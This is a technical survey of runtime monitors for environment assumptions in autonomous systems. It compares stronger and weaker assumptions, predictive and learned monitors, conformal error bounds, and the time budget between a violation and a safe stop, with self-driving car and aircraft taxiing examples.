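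An assumption has to be stronger when sensors are missing, because the monitor must give the same verdict to any two traces that produce the same readings. If one of them is dangerous, the monitor must reject both, even if the other is harmless. The weakest assumption that a given set of sensors can check therefore permits a sequence of readings only if every trace that could have produced it is harmless.

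A weaker assumption can also be harder to prove sufficient. Gaaloul and colleagues' model checker could often handle separate limits on each signal, but failed to reach a conclusion when an assumption combined several signals arithmetically, as in αx + βy < c. But separate limits are a much stronger assumption. If x and y cannot be negative and the true condition is x + y < 1, the best pair of separate limits is x < 0.5 and y < 0.5, which covers only half of the permitted area. With three signals, the best separate limits cover 22% of the permitted volume.

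### Deadlines for liveness assumptions

For the arbiter that shares a bus between two components, the weak assumption was G F p, where p means that the lock on the bus is off. A monitor can detect a failure only if an engineer adds a deadline, so that the lock must be off at least once in every k consecutive steps:

G(p ∨ X p ∨ … ∨ Xᵏ⁻¹ p)

The monitor is a counter that resets to 0 whenever p holds and otherwise goes up by 1. The monitor reports *false* when the counter would reach k. The counter takes k values, from 0 to k − 1, so it needs log₂ k bits, rounded up. No monitor can use fewer bits, because it has to distinguish all k cases: each number of steps without p, from 0 to k − 1, leaves a different number of steps before a violation. A deadline of 90 seconds at 200 steps per second takes 15 bits.

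The new assumption is stronger than G F p, however large k is. A lock that comes off at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on satisfies G F p, but the gaps between those steps eventually exceed any fixed k. The stronger assumption lets the monitor detect a violation and the arbiter give a stronger guarantee. If the arbiter needs one unlocked step per grant and serves the two components in turn, it can answer every request within 2k steps.

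A longer deadline weakens the assumption, requires a larger counter and delays the alarm. The fourth column of this table shows the average time to the first alarm if a coin toss decided at each step whether the lock was off.

| Deadline k | Memory | Alarm comes at | Average wait for first alarm | Dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 bit | 2nd locked step in a row | 6 steps | 0.694 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 4th | 30 steps | 0.947 |
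| 8 | 3 bits | 8th | 510 steps | 0.997 |
| none (G F p) | – | never | – | 1 |

The last column uses an idea from *A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (2018), which assigns a number to each assumption so that engineers can compare even those that inclusion leaves unordered. One of its two quantities, *entropy*, comes from counting the different prefixes of length n that the assumption permits:

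H = lim sup (1/n) log_r (number of permitted prefixes of length n)

Here r is the number of possible observations at each step, which is 2 for a single yes-or-no signal. An assumption that permits every prefix has entropy 1. For k = 2, the number of permitted prefixes grows like the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 per step, so the entropy is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694. The other quantity, *Hausdorff dimension*, comes from the study of fractals and equals entropy for these deadline assumptions.

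The dimension never ranks a weaker assumption below a stronger one, but it can give both the same value. For example, G F p has dimension 1, the same as no assumption. The paper acknowledges this and offers a refined measure that limits how often it happens.

The dimension can also mislead someone choosing a monitor, because it counts permitted behaviours without regard to how often they occur, and the number of needless alarms depends on that frequency. For k = 8, the dimension is 0.997, which suggests an assumption that hardly restricts the environment. With the coin-toss lock and 200 steps per second, however, its monitor would raise the first alarm after about two and a half seconds.

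### Why the stronger assumption fails first

The relation between strength and time has a short proof. Let S and W be assumptions, with S stronger than W. A finite trace *refutes* an assumption if no continuation of the trace satisfies that assumption.

1. Suppose a finite trace u refutes W, so no continuation of u satisfies W.
2. Every trace that satisfies S also satisfies W.
3. So no continuation of u satisfies S either, and u refutes S.

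An ideal monitor raises the alarm at the first step where the trace refutes its assumption. On every trace, the ideal monitor of S therefore raises the alarm no later than the ideal monitor of W. If both are safety assumptions, every violation eventually triggers an alarm. However, the monitor of S raises more alarms, because it also raises them on traces that violate S but satisfy W.

The proof shows that a stronger assumption gives a warning no later than a weaker one, but not necessarily earlier. For example, adding "and no driver sounds the horn" strengthens the lane-change assumption, but it adds alarms without adding warning time. Strengthening an assumption helps only if it rules out traces that lead towards danger. The proof also assumes ideal monitors, so a stronger assumption whose monitor delays its verdict by two seconds can give a later warning than a weaker one with an eager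 monitor.

Requiring T steps of warning also determines exactly how much the assumption must forbid. Call a finite trace *T-safe* if nothing that can happen in the next T steps would break the guarantee. Let W_T be the assumption that the trace is T-safe at every step. If the guarantee breaks at step n, the trace was not T-safe at step n − T, so the monitor of W_T had raised its alarm by then. No weaker assumption can guarantee T steps of warning, because if it permits a trace that is not T-safe at some step, a breach could follow within T steps and the alarm would come too late.

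W_0 is the guarantee itself, which gives no warning. A trace that is safe for the next T + 1 steps is also safe for the next T, so each extra step of warning either strengthens the assumption or leaves it unchanged.

Sometimes W_T rules out nearly everything. Suppose another car is driving 1 metre to the side of the autonomous car and could swerve towards it at 1 m/s. A collision is then always possible within one second. A monitor that must give two seconds of warning therefore has to raise the alarm whenever a car is alongside, which in city traffic would be most of the time.

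### Three assumptions for the lane change

In the lane-change example, the autonomous car travels at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop. As before, the calculation ignores the forward motion of the cars in the right lane. Suppose car C, 50 m ahead in the middle of its lane, starts to drift left at 0.8 m/s. If the autonomous car does nothing, it hits car C after 2.5 seconds. To stop in time, it must start braking within 0.5 seconds, while car C is at least 40 m away. The alarm therefore needs a lead time of at least 2 seconds.

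| Assumption | Behaviour permitted | Data and computation | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No car crosses the lane line | Any movement within the lane | Lateral positions; one comparison per car | 1.875 s |
| Cars within 40 m keep to lateral-speed limits | Slow drifting nearby, anything further away | Distances and lateral speeds; one comparison per car | 2 s |
| A safe response exists for the joint state of all cars | Anything the autonomous car can still escape | Positions and speeds on all sides, road surface, free space; a search over responses | 2 s |

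The assumption about the line takes the fewest resources to monitor, but its alarm comes last. Car C's side is half a metre from the line and touches it after 0.625 seconds. By then only 37.5 m are left, and even if the autonomous car brakes at once, it hits car C at 5 m/s. The alarm is late because the monitor uses car C's position but not its sideways speed. Storing one more position per car would let the monitor estimate that speed.

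However, the assumption about the line is not weaker than the speed limits, because it rules out a lane change 200 m ahead that they allow. It also allows a quick wobble nearby that they rule out, so neither assumption implies the other. The proof therefore doesn't show which alarm comes first, and the calculation is needed to determine that.

The third assumption is weaker than the second if nobody is following closely and both monitors predict that cars will keep their current lateral speed. Whenever the speed limits hold, braking is a safe response. The autonomous car can also move half a metre to the left within its lane, which widens the gap from 1 to 1.5 m. A car 40 m ahead could then drift at up to 0.375 m/s instead of 0.25. To permit the faster drift, the monitor must verify that the space on the left is free.

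The monitor also has to compute much more. If each of five cars can stay, drift or pull out, they have 243 possible joint moves. Two decisions in a row give 59,049 possible sequences, and the monitor may have to examine all of them for every response it considers.

In the example, the second and third alarms both come at the last possible moment, so a delay of half a second before braking would make them useless. An engineer can fix the second alarm by applying the limits to all cars within 50 m. The alarm about car C then comes half a second earlier, as soon as the car starts to drift. The limit at the far edge falls from 0.25 to about 0.22 m/s, because the manoeuvre now takes 4.5 seconds. However, the monitor then raises an alarm for every car between 40 and 50 m away that drifts faster than this, including those that would soon have returned to the middle of their lane.

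### Learned monitors for operational design domains

Engineers can set speed limits because they know how a car brakes, but they don't have the same knowledge of when a neural network will misread a camera image. Several groups have used simulations to try to learn the boundary of an automated system's *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which it is designed to work.

*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) restates a definition of the operational design domain (ODD) by Hazem Torfah and colleagues. The map obs keeps only the parts of a system trace that the monitor can observe, and the *prediction horizon* is d steps. A sequence of observations σ belongs to the ODD if, for every system trace τ with obs(τ) = σ, every continuation of τ by d steps satisfies the specification.

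Each "every" in this definition can shrink the ODD. With fewer sensors, more traces share the same observations, and one dangerous trace among them excludes the rest. A longer horizon leaves more time for something to go wrong. Cluitmans's formula, as printed, covers continuations with all conceivable inputs and outputs, even ones that the system would never produce. Read literally, this would leave most ODDs empty, so the definition makes sense only for continuations that can actually occur.

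Like the mining of assumptions from simulations, the learning method trains a decision tree on labelled runs and refines it with counterexamples. The survey *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a version that treats the trained system as a black box. The specification that labels the runs can refer to events that the system cannot observe, because the simulator has access to them. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* describes such a framework and evaluates it on a driving case study.

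*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a wing camera to estimate the plane's distance from the centreline. The plane must get within 2.5 m of the line within 10 seconds and stay there. The researchers labelled each moment of 500 simulations as good if the plane then met a smoothed version of this requirement, which skipped the next 5 time steps and required success in at least 8 of the 10 after those.

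The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the plane's starting position. It raised most of its alarms on clear afternoons, when the plane's shadow caused the network to make errors. Even with this monitor, the plane often left the runway near the markers 1,000 feet along it, where black skid marks covered the centreline.

The second monitor also received a signal for skid marks and used the last ten time steps. After ten steps on skid marks, it switched control to a simulated human controller, which steered the plane back to the middle. Once the plane had passed the marks, TaxiNet took over again.

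Without the skid-mark signal, a monitor could have avoided these failures only by rejecting every run that came near the markers, in any weather. The signal and the longer window made a much weaker assumption safe, but they also made learning harder. Torfah and colleagues count 6,144 combinations of hour, cloud type, rain level, starting position and skid marks after a coarse discretization. Storing ten steps of skid marks instead of one raises the number to about 3.1 million.

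The window also delays the alarm. Small patches of skid marks do no lasting harm, so waiting avoids needless alarms, but meanwhile the network is steering by images in which it cannot detect the line.

Torfah and colleagues weighted the learning so that the tree would err toward false alarms rather than missed dangers. They report that this produced more false alarms and fewer missed departures from the runway, but give no error rates.

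Cluitmans measured the trade-off in three simulated scenarios in which a moving car must not hit a parked one. He recorded the share of runs with an alarm, the share with a collision, and how often alarms came too late. He used the alarm rate because he could not tell which alarms were false: once the car brakes in response to an alarm, the simulation no longer shows whether it would have crashed. The collision rate includes crashes after a correct alarm that left too little room to brake. In the simple scenario, collisions became very rare and the alarm rate remained stable. In more complex ones, the trees overfitted the training data and raised far more alarms than the number of collisions justified.

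More recent experiments measure how much tolerating false alarms can help. In *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car 15 neural-network controllers, each trained for different conditions. The monitor picks the controller most likely to meet the specification, or a slow fail-safe controller if its confidence in all of them is too low. In a lane-keeping task, the monitor's inputs are the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distance to the car ahead, which give 140 combinations. A second task adds the distance to the nearest pedestrian, raising the total to 700, and also requires the car to avoid collisions.

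Luque-Cerpa and colleagues then let the monitor switch to the fail-safe controller needlessly in 5, 10, 20 or 30% of cases. When the controllers together covered all the tested conditions, the share of runs that met the specification rose with this tolerance. But even with a rate of needless switches that few passengers would accept, it reached at most 80% in lane keeping and 70% in the second task.

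In this study, monitors based on logistic regression, which only adds up weighted features, did better than neural networks that used more computation and were trained on the same amount of data. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues prove that their learned monitor approaches the best logistic monitor as training continues. The proof assumes that the logistic model describes the true probability of a violation, and it does not establish how safe the best monitor is. The monitors are not designed to give early warning, since the researchers leave the prediction of future contexts to later work.

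### How much of the world to model

The skid marks raise the general question of which parts of the world the model includes, which I'll call its *perimeter*. A wider perimeter can make a weaker assumption sufficient. If the robot at the two doors can read a display that names the right door, it is enough to assume about the doors that at least one will eventually open. The robot must then also assume that the display is correct, which replaces part of the original assumption about the doors.

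The 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* describes a car that only has to keep its distance from other objects but might also track traffic lights, the number of vehicles nearby, whether people are driving them, and what those drivers intend. An assumption about intentions could rule out every dangerous driver and no others. But no sensor measures intentions, so the monitor would depend on an estimate that may come from a neural network.

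For this reason, Torfah and colleagues recommend leaving out data that the monitor can observe but cannot rely on. The TaxiNet monitor does not use the camera images or the network's output, because its purpose is to detect when those are wrong. Torfah and colleagues also note that people find it harder to understand and check a monitor with many inputs.

Adding a variable is worthwhile if its value would change what the system should do. Skid marks were worth adding because the plane needed a different controller on them. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues found a case where an extra variable would have helped little. Their monitor could not reliably tell heavy rain at noon from heavy rain at sunset, and in some training runs it chose the intended controller only half the time. These errors had little effect because the two controllers performed almost equally well in both conditions. An engineer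 who wants fewer false alarms should therefore look for situations that the monitor can't tell apart but that need different responses. Collecting more data about the same variables doesn't help with these, and neither does combining several monitors in a vote, because they all lack the same information.

### Whether to settle for a stronger assumption

Strengthening an assumption never invalidates the proof that the system is safe while the assumption holds, and it may be the only way to get a proof at all, as it was for the ESAIL satellite. The alarm also comes no later, and it comes earlier if the engineer strengthens the right part. A stronger assumption can also make the alarm easier for an operator to understand, because "a car within 50 m is drifting too fast" is clearer than "the search found no safe response".

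Torfah and colleagues consider monitors that never miss a danger generally too conservative, and expect people to disregard the many alarms. They would rather accept some missed dangers, but penalize missed dangers more heavily than false alarms. That is reasonable for TaxiNet, which had no proof to protect, but less attractive where engineers have proved a guarantee. There, after one missed violation of an assumption, the system continues without the protection of the proof and nobody knows.

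Stronger assumptions also cause a problem for synthesized controllers, because they fail more often, and once an assumption has failed, the specification no longer requires anything of the controller. An arbiter built on the assumption that a lock lasts at most 100 steps may permanently stop serving requests after a single lock of 101 steps, although it could easily have continued.

Engineers can avoid this by using two assumptions, a weak one for synthesis and a stronger one for the monitor. The arbiter's controller would have to work as long as the lock always comes off again eventually, while the monitor would raise the alarm at the 100th locked step in a row. After the alarm, the controller still has to serve every request as long as the weak assumption holds. For safety assumptions, the stronger one fails no later than the weak one, and the time between the two failures is warning time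 in which the guarantee still holds. False alarms also do less damage, because the system can respond mildly, for instance by slowing down, while its controller keeps working.

This arrangement requires a controller that works under the weak assumption, and sometimes none exists. It also doesn't reduce the number of alarms, which still depends on the stronger assumption.

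## Predicting a violation before it happens

A stronger assumption can give earlier warning, but it also raises more alarms. Engineers can instead keep the assumption unchanged and build a monitor that predicts violations. The trace alone isn't enough for this, so the monitor also needs either a model of what can happen next or recordings of earlier runs.

### Forecasts from a model

Under the NASA flight rule, an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of the takeoff command, and an ordinary monitor can't report a violation any earlier than that. Now suppose the monitor has a model in which the aircraft climbs at no more than 30 feet per second. It then needs at least 20 seconds to reach 600 feet, so if it is still on the runway just after the 20-second mark, the monitor can report the violation 20 seconds early. In general, it can do so as soon as

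altitude + 30 × (seconds left) < 600

The monitor for the water heater followed the same rule, which researchers call *predictive semantics*. The verdict on a formula φ depends on Cont(σ), the set of infinite continuations that the model M permits after the trace σ. The verdict is *true* if φ holds on στ for every τ in Cont(σ), *false* if φ fails on στ for every such τ, and *undecided* otherwise.

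A model that permits everything gives the ordinary verdicts, and a model that permits less can give earlier ones.

The monitor reports *false* only when the violation has become inevitable. If φ is the guarantee and M includes everything the system could do, the alarm comes too late to prevent the violation. If φ is an environment assumption, the alarm is still useful, because the system may be able to keep its guarantee after the assumption fails.

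### A rover in a nuclear store

Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro (2026), in *Predictive Varanus*, apply this rule to a rover that patrols a simulated nuclear waste store. The rover drives to five waypoints and measures the radiation at each. After a green reading it continues, and after an orange or red one it must return to the entry point and abort the mission. An existing design model describes this behaviour in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a notation for the order in which events may happen. The monitor reuses that model:

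1. A tool lists every reachable state of the model and the events that lead from one state to another. Where a run can end, it adds a loop, so that every run is infinite and LTL applies.
2. Another tool translates φ and ¬φ into *Büchi automata*. Such an automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts it if some run on that trace visits accepting states infinitely often.
3. The monitor combines the model with each automaton. A state of the combination is a pair of one model state and one automaton state.
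4. After each event, the monitor updates the set of pairs that fit the trace. If no pair for φ can still lead to acceptance, the verdict is *false*. If no pair for ¬φ can, the verdict is *true*.

Before step 4, an older tool called Varanus checks whether the model permits the event and rejects the trace if it doesn't. This check has to come first because if the model permits no continuation, "every continuation satisfies φ" and "every continuation violates φ" are both trivially true.

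| Run | Property | Verdict | Event of the verdict | Event that makes it explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings green | The rover completes its mission | true | 25 | 25 |
| All readings green | The rover visits all waypoints | true | 17 | 25 |
| Red reading | The rover completes its mission | false | 9 | 11 |
| Red reading | A hazard leads to an abort | true | 10 | 11 |
| Orange reading | The rover completes its mission | false | 13 | 15 |

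An ordinary eager monitor would achieve the largest gain, eight events, without prediction. It would also report *true* once the rover has visited the last waypoint, because by then every "eventually" in the formula has come true. The gain of two events after a red or orange reading depends on the model. Without the model, a monitor could not rule out completion even after the abort, since nothing in the formula forbids completing a mission after aborting it. Ferrando and colleagues count events rather than seconds, so the time gained from two events depends on how long the drive back takes.

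On the rover, monitoring took 1.84 milliseconds per event, most of it for prediction. In densely connected artificial models, prediction took 0.2 milliseconds per event with 10 states, 65 with 100 and at least 700 with 200. A car at 20 m/s travels 14 metres in 700 milliseconds. Ferrando and colleagues attribute this cost to the current implementation. Some of the work could certainly move to the preparation phase, because whether a pair can still lead to acceptance doesn't depend on the trace.

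### Clocks and countdowns

Many assumptions contain limits in seconds. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, therefore use *timed automata*, which are automata with clocks. Their example has two abstract events, a and b. Here, let a mean that a traffic warden raises a stop sign, and b that a vehicle enters the junction. The property is

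F[0, 10] a ∧ G[0, 20] ¬b

The warden must raise the sign within 10 seconds, and no vehicle may enter for 20 seconds. An ordinary monitor can't confirm this before the 20 seconds are over. A monitor can sometimes confirm it sooner if it assumes that no vehicle enters during the first second, or within 10 seconds after the warden raises the sign. If the warden raises it at second 10 and no vehicle has entered by then, this monitor can report *true* immediately. The verdict confirms that the requirements are met rather than warning of a violation, but it lets a car that has to wait for it set off sooner.

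If the warden raises the sign at second 0 and again at second 10, the monitor can report *true* without observing the vehicles. But then it can't detect a driver who ignores the sign, because the out-of-model verdict requires an observation that contradicts the assumption.

A verdict of *false* doesn't show how far away the violation is. *Anticipatory Recurrent Monitoring with Uncertainty and Assumptions*, by Kallwies, Leucker and colleagues, proposes monitors that output two numbers (n, m) at each step. For a violation, n is the minimum number of steps until it happens, and m is the maximum. If only m is infinite, the violation may never happen, and if both are infinite, it can't happen.

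The numbers come from the graph of the monitor's states. A state in which the violation has happened gets (0, 0). For any other state, n is one more than the smallest n among its successors, and m is one more than the largest m among them. If the monitor can cycle forever from a state without a violation, m is infinite for that state.

Take the arbiter whose bus lock must be off at least once in every 100 steps. Suppose a model includes the rule that a lock never comes off once it has stayed on for 50 steps.

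| Locked steps so far | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (100, ∞) | (100, ∞) |
| 49 | (51, ∞) | (51, ∞) |
| 50 | (50, ∞) | (50, 50) |
| 99 | (1, ∞) | (1, 1) |

Under the model, the violation becomes inevitable 50 steps before it happens. A system that needs 60 steps to respond would have to raise the alarm earlier, at n = 60, when the lock might still come off. Raising the alarm whenever n ≤ T amounts to monitoring a stronger assumption and produces the same extra alarms.

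The published search procedure has an error. It revisits states and overwrites finished results, so depending on the order of its visits, it can store "never" for a state from which a violation is possible. For the lock, this can happen to every state except the one with 99 locked steps. Searching backwards from the violation gives the correct n. Kallwies and colleagues had not yet implemented their method or tried it on a realistic case.

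### When the model is wrong

Model-based forecasts are hardest to trust when an environment assumption is failing, because the designers have already misjudged the environment once and may have misjudged it in the model too. Suppose an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds, and the model assumes it climbs at 30 feet per second. The monitor raises an alarm if the aircraft is still on the runway at 20 seconds. If the aircraft can actually climb at 40 feet per second, it can wait until 25 seconds and still meet the deadline, so the alarm is false. If damage limits it to 20 feet per second, the violation is certain after 10 seconds, and the alarm comes 10 seconds late.

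An engineer who is unsure of the climb rate should therefore choose a high value. A model that allows more than can actually happen delays the verdicts but never makes them wrong, and they still come no later than an ordinary monitor's.

The conformance check in Predictive Varanus only partly solves this problem because, like any out-of-model verdict, its result may come after the system has acted on a wrong forecast. In one test by Ferrando and colleagues, the rover continued its inspection after a red reading, and the check rejected this at the first illegal event, with no gain in time. The check also never detects a model that permits too much. For example, a damaged aircraft that climbs slowly is still within the 30-foot limit.

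The model must also be separate from the assumption it helps to monitor. If an engineer builds the assumption into the model, every continuation the model permits will satisfy the assumption, and the monitor can never predict a violation. The climb rate is useful because it limits what the aircraft can do but doesn't require it to take off on time.

### Forecasts from recorded runs

No comparable physical limit determines when the driver of car B will pull out. Engineers can train a neural network to forecast the car's movement, but they also need to know how far to trust it. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that derives an error bound from past runs. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, apply it to temporal logic:

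1. Train a predictor on some of the recorded runs.
2. On k other runs, the *calibration runs*, forecast the signal and compute the formula's robustness on both the forecast and the actual signal. The error R is the forecast robustness minus the actual one, so a positive error means that the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors and take the pth smallest as the bound C, where p = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and δ is the accepted probability that the bound is too small.
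4. In operation, subtract C from the forecast robustness and raise the alarm if the result is zero or less.

The guarantee is

P(actual robustness ≥ forecast robustness − C) ≥ 1 − δ

The guarantee requires that the new run come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The new run's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the k + 1 errors, so it is among the p smallest with a probability of at least p/(k + 1). The guarantee holds for any predictor, but a bad one makes C larger.

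Suppose there are 99 calibration runs and δ is 0.05, so p is 95. The assumption is that car B drifts at less than 0.5 m/s for the next two seconds. The predictor forecasts a peak of 0.35 m/s, which gives a robustness of 0.15. If the 95th smallest error is 0.10, the lower bound is 0.05 and the monitor raises no alarm.

Forecasts usually become less accurate as they reach further ahead. If C is 0.20 for a four-second window, the same forecast gives a lower bound of −0.05. The monitor then raises the alarm even though the predicted speed is well within the limit.

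The number of calibration runs limits how small the error probability δ can be. If p is larger than k, C is infinite and the alarm never stops. A δ of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and a δ of one in a million requires at least 999,999.

Lindemann and colleagues also describe an indirect method, which bounds the error of each predicted state and then computes the worst-case robustness within those bounds. They tested both methods on simulations of an F-16 aircraft and a self-driving car.

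### What the 95% refers to

The guarantee is an average over all runs. If a tenth of the runs take place on ice, a monitor that is right in only 59% of those runs and 99% of the rest still reaches 95% overall.

Rare violations cause a more serious problem. Suppose car B breaks its limit in 2% of runs. A monitor with δ = 0.05 could miss all of these violations and still meet its guarantee, because it may be wrong in 5% of all runs. An engineer would have to make δ much smaller or bound the share of violations that the monitor misses. Lindemann and colleagues mention earlier work that takes the second approach.

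*Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this problem. Its monitors receive only images and estimate quantities such as the clearance in front of the vehicle. The monitors evaluate formulas about the recent past instead of forecasting, but their errors are calibrated in the same way, with a coverage target of 90%. In a test on driving data from Waymo, one safety condition held 96% of the time. One monitor met the coverage target but certified as safe 31.9% of the moments when the condition was violated.

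The 90% in that test refers to a single randomly chosen moment. Hoxha and colleagues also calibrated the monitors so that, in 90% of runs, the bound would hold at every moment. This removed the false certifications in their tests, but the share of moments the same monitor certified as safe fell from 85% to 52%.

One experiment compared two ways of handling longer time windows in a simulated crossing with pedestrians. A *rolling* monitor estimates the current values at each step and combines them over the window, so its error bound must cover the worst step. A *semantic-basis* monitor estimates the result for the whole window directly. The table shows results for the condition that the space ahead has stayed clear, which was true almost all the time.

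| Window (steps back) | Rolling: error bound | Rolling: certified safe | Semantic basis: error bound | Semantic basis: certified safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 98.6% | 0.33 | 98.9% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 95.8% | 0.39 | 96.7% |
| 16 | 2.25 | 60.0% | 0.56 | 87.4% |

If a system treated every uncertified moment as an alarm, the rolling monitor would raise false alarms about 40% of the time with the longest window, and the semantic-basis monitor about 13%. Both tests used overhead images of 64 by 64 pixels, which the researchers rendered from recorded movements for the Waymo data. A car's own cameras would probably produce larger errors.

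### Several possible futures

A car approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or go straight. If one of these is dangerous, a single error bound has to cover both safe and dangerous outcomes, and the monitor can't identify the dangerous choice. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) calculates a separate range of robustness for each choice, or *mode*. A generative model produces many possible futures, a classifier sorts them by mode, and the monitor calibrates each mode's range separately.

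In three of five tests, the combined ranges for all modes were 43 to 53% narrower than a single range. They were 18% wider in a fourth test, where the modes had similar outcomes. In the fifth, two of the four modes were rare, and some ranges were infinite. A monitor that alarms whenever the range includes a violation would sound continuously for as long as the range was infinite. Cairoli and colleagues state that every mode reached the target of 90% coverage, but their figures include modes with 86.2% and 86.6%.

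In these tests, the monitored vehicle chooses the mode, so the ranges can help it choose a safe route. When the uncertainty comes from another driver's choice, the vehicle has to be ready for every mode that is still possible. For each new car or pedestrian, the method adds simulated movements and recalibrates on them, so the guarantee depends on how well the simulated movements match the real ones.

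### When deployment differs from calibration

Calibration runs often come from a simulator. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, allow the distribution of real runs to differ from that of simulated runs by up to a limit ε. One of their measures of this difference is the largest gap, over all events, between an event's probability in simulation and in the real world. If ε is 3% by this measure, a bound that covers 98% of simulated runs covers at least 95% of real ones. In the example with 99 runs, the engineer would use the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th.

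The bound therefore grows. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the method, also shows this in its experiments. If ε is 5% or more, the method cannot guarantee 95% coverage with any finite bound. Zhao and colleagues tested the new version on simulated drone swarms, where a drone that ignores the common plan can cause the shift.

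They acknowledge that engineers often don't know ε exactly and have to choose it as a safety margin. But when an environment assumption fails unexpectedly, the change may exceed that margin. Their definition also excludes any event that has zero probability in the simulator, so the guarantee doesn't cover a mattress on the road if the simulator never puts one there.

With some data from deployment, engineers can estimate how much deployment differs from calibration instead of guessing. In *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) give more weight to calibration runs that are more typical of deployment. They use the weights to learn STL formulas rather than to forecast signals, and the weights can't help with conditions that haven't appeared before.

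A forecasting monitor can also check its calibration by comparing past forecasts with what happened. With δ = 0.05, the error should exceed C in about one forecast in 20. If such errors were independent, three in a row would have a probability of about 1 in 8,000, which would be a good reason to stop trusting the bound. This check plays the same role as the conformance check for a model, but it is slower, because three non-overlapping two-second forecasts take six seconds to check.

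## How much time passes between a violation and a safe state

Li and colleagues' T-step cut measures warning time in game moves, starting from the alarm. On a road, engineers need to measure it in seconds and start from the violation, because some time passes before the monitor can detect the violation.

### The time budget

Five delays separate a violation from a safe state:

- *sampling*: the wait for the next sensor reading, which is at worst one full sampling interval;
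- *estimation*: the time the monitor needs to collect enough readings to calculate a quantity such as lateral speed;
- *verdict*: the time the monitor then waits or computes before it reports *false*;
- *switching*: the time the system needs to choose a response and start it, including the time for the brakes to build up pressure;
- *manoeuvre*: the response itself, such as braking to a stop.

Together they must fit into the time before the earliest possible harm:

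t_sampling + t_estimation + t_verdict + t_switching + t_manoeuvre ≤ t_harm

Both sides start at the violation. What remains of t_harm after the first three delays is the lead time.

Each delay has to be a worst-case value, because a violation may coincide with the monitor's slowest evaluation. The average computing times that many papers on monitoring report are therefore not enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety methods for robots, lists as an open research problem a worst-case analysis from the neural network through communication and control to the stopping distance.

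In Seshia's lane-change example, the autonomous car reacts instantly, so braking is the only delay. The table adds illustrative values for the other delays. The last row gives the drift limit for a car at the far end of the stopping distance. That car must not close the 1 m gap before the autonomous car has stopped.

| | No delay | Automatic braking | Driver brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0 | 0.005 s | 0.005 s |
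| Estimation | 0 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Verdict | 0 | under 0.001 s | under 0.001 s |
| Switching | 0 | 0.195 s | 2.5 s |
| Braking | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |
| Total | 4 s | 4.3 s | 6.6 s |
| Stopping distance | 40 m | 46 m | 92 m |
| Drift limit | 0.25 m/s | 0.23 m/s | 0.15 m/s |

At 20 m/s, a delay of 0.3 seconds adds 6 m to the stopping distance, and the driver's 2.5 seconds alone add 50 m.

The original limit of 1/4 m/s does not allow for such delays. If the brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the violation, the autonomous car is still moving at 1.5 m/s when the gap closes. The engineer therefore has to tighten the limit to 1/4.3 m/s and apply it to all cars within 46 m.

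If a human driver has to respond, the limit falls to 0.15 m/s and applies to every car within 92 m. A car in that range that drifts 15 cm sideways in a second would set off the alarm.

### The best estimation window

Shortening a delay doesn't always help. Suppose the LiDAR can locate car B's side to within 1 cm, and the monitor calculates lateral speed from two positions measured w seconds apart. The calculated speed can then be wrong by up to 0.02/w m/s. To catch every violation, the monitor has to subtract this error from the limit. All the other delays for automatic braking add up to 4.2 seconds, so the alarm threshold is

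1/(4.2 + w) − 0.02/w

| Window w | Limit on true speed | Possible error | Alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.233 m/s | 0.200 m/s | 0.033 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 0.222 m/s | 0.067 m/s | 0.156 m/s |
| 0.7 s | 0.204 m/s | 0.029 m/s | 0.176 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 0.175 m/s | 0.013 m/s | 0.162 m/s |

The best window is about 0.7 seconds, because it allows the most drifting before the alarm. With a shorter window, measurement errors cause more needless alarms, while a longer one leaves the car less time to brake. The 0.1 seconds in the earlier table would require more accurate measurements or a filter that combines many measurements.

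### How badly the environment breaks the assumption

The right-hand side of the inequality, t_harm, depends on what the environment does after the violation. If car B drifts only slightly faster than its limit, the gap lasts almost 4.3 seconds and the budget is nearly sufficient. But a driver who decides to change lanes exceeds the limit by more than that, so the gap closes sooner.

Suppose drivers can accelerate laterally at 1 m/s². A car that was not drifting can then close the 1 m gap in about 1.4 seconds (√2), so no limit on lateral speed can give 4.3 seconds of warning about it. If that car is 40 m ahead and we again ignore its forward motion, the autonomous car hits it at almost 8 m/s, even though the brakes engage 0.3 seconds after the driver begins to pull out.

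To calculate t_harm, an engineer therefore needs a second, weaker assumption that limits how the environment behaves once the first one has failed, in this example a limit on lateral acceleration. If that limit leaves too little time, the autonomous car has to drive more slowly or keep further to the left before anyone pulls out, because a faster monitor won't help.

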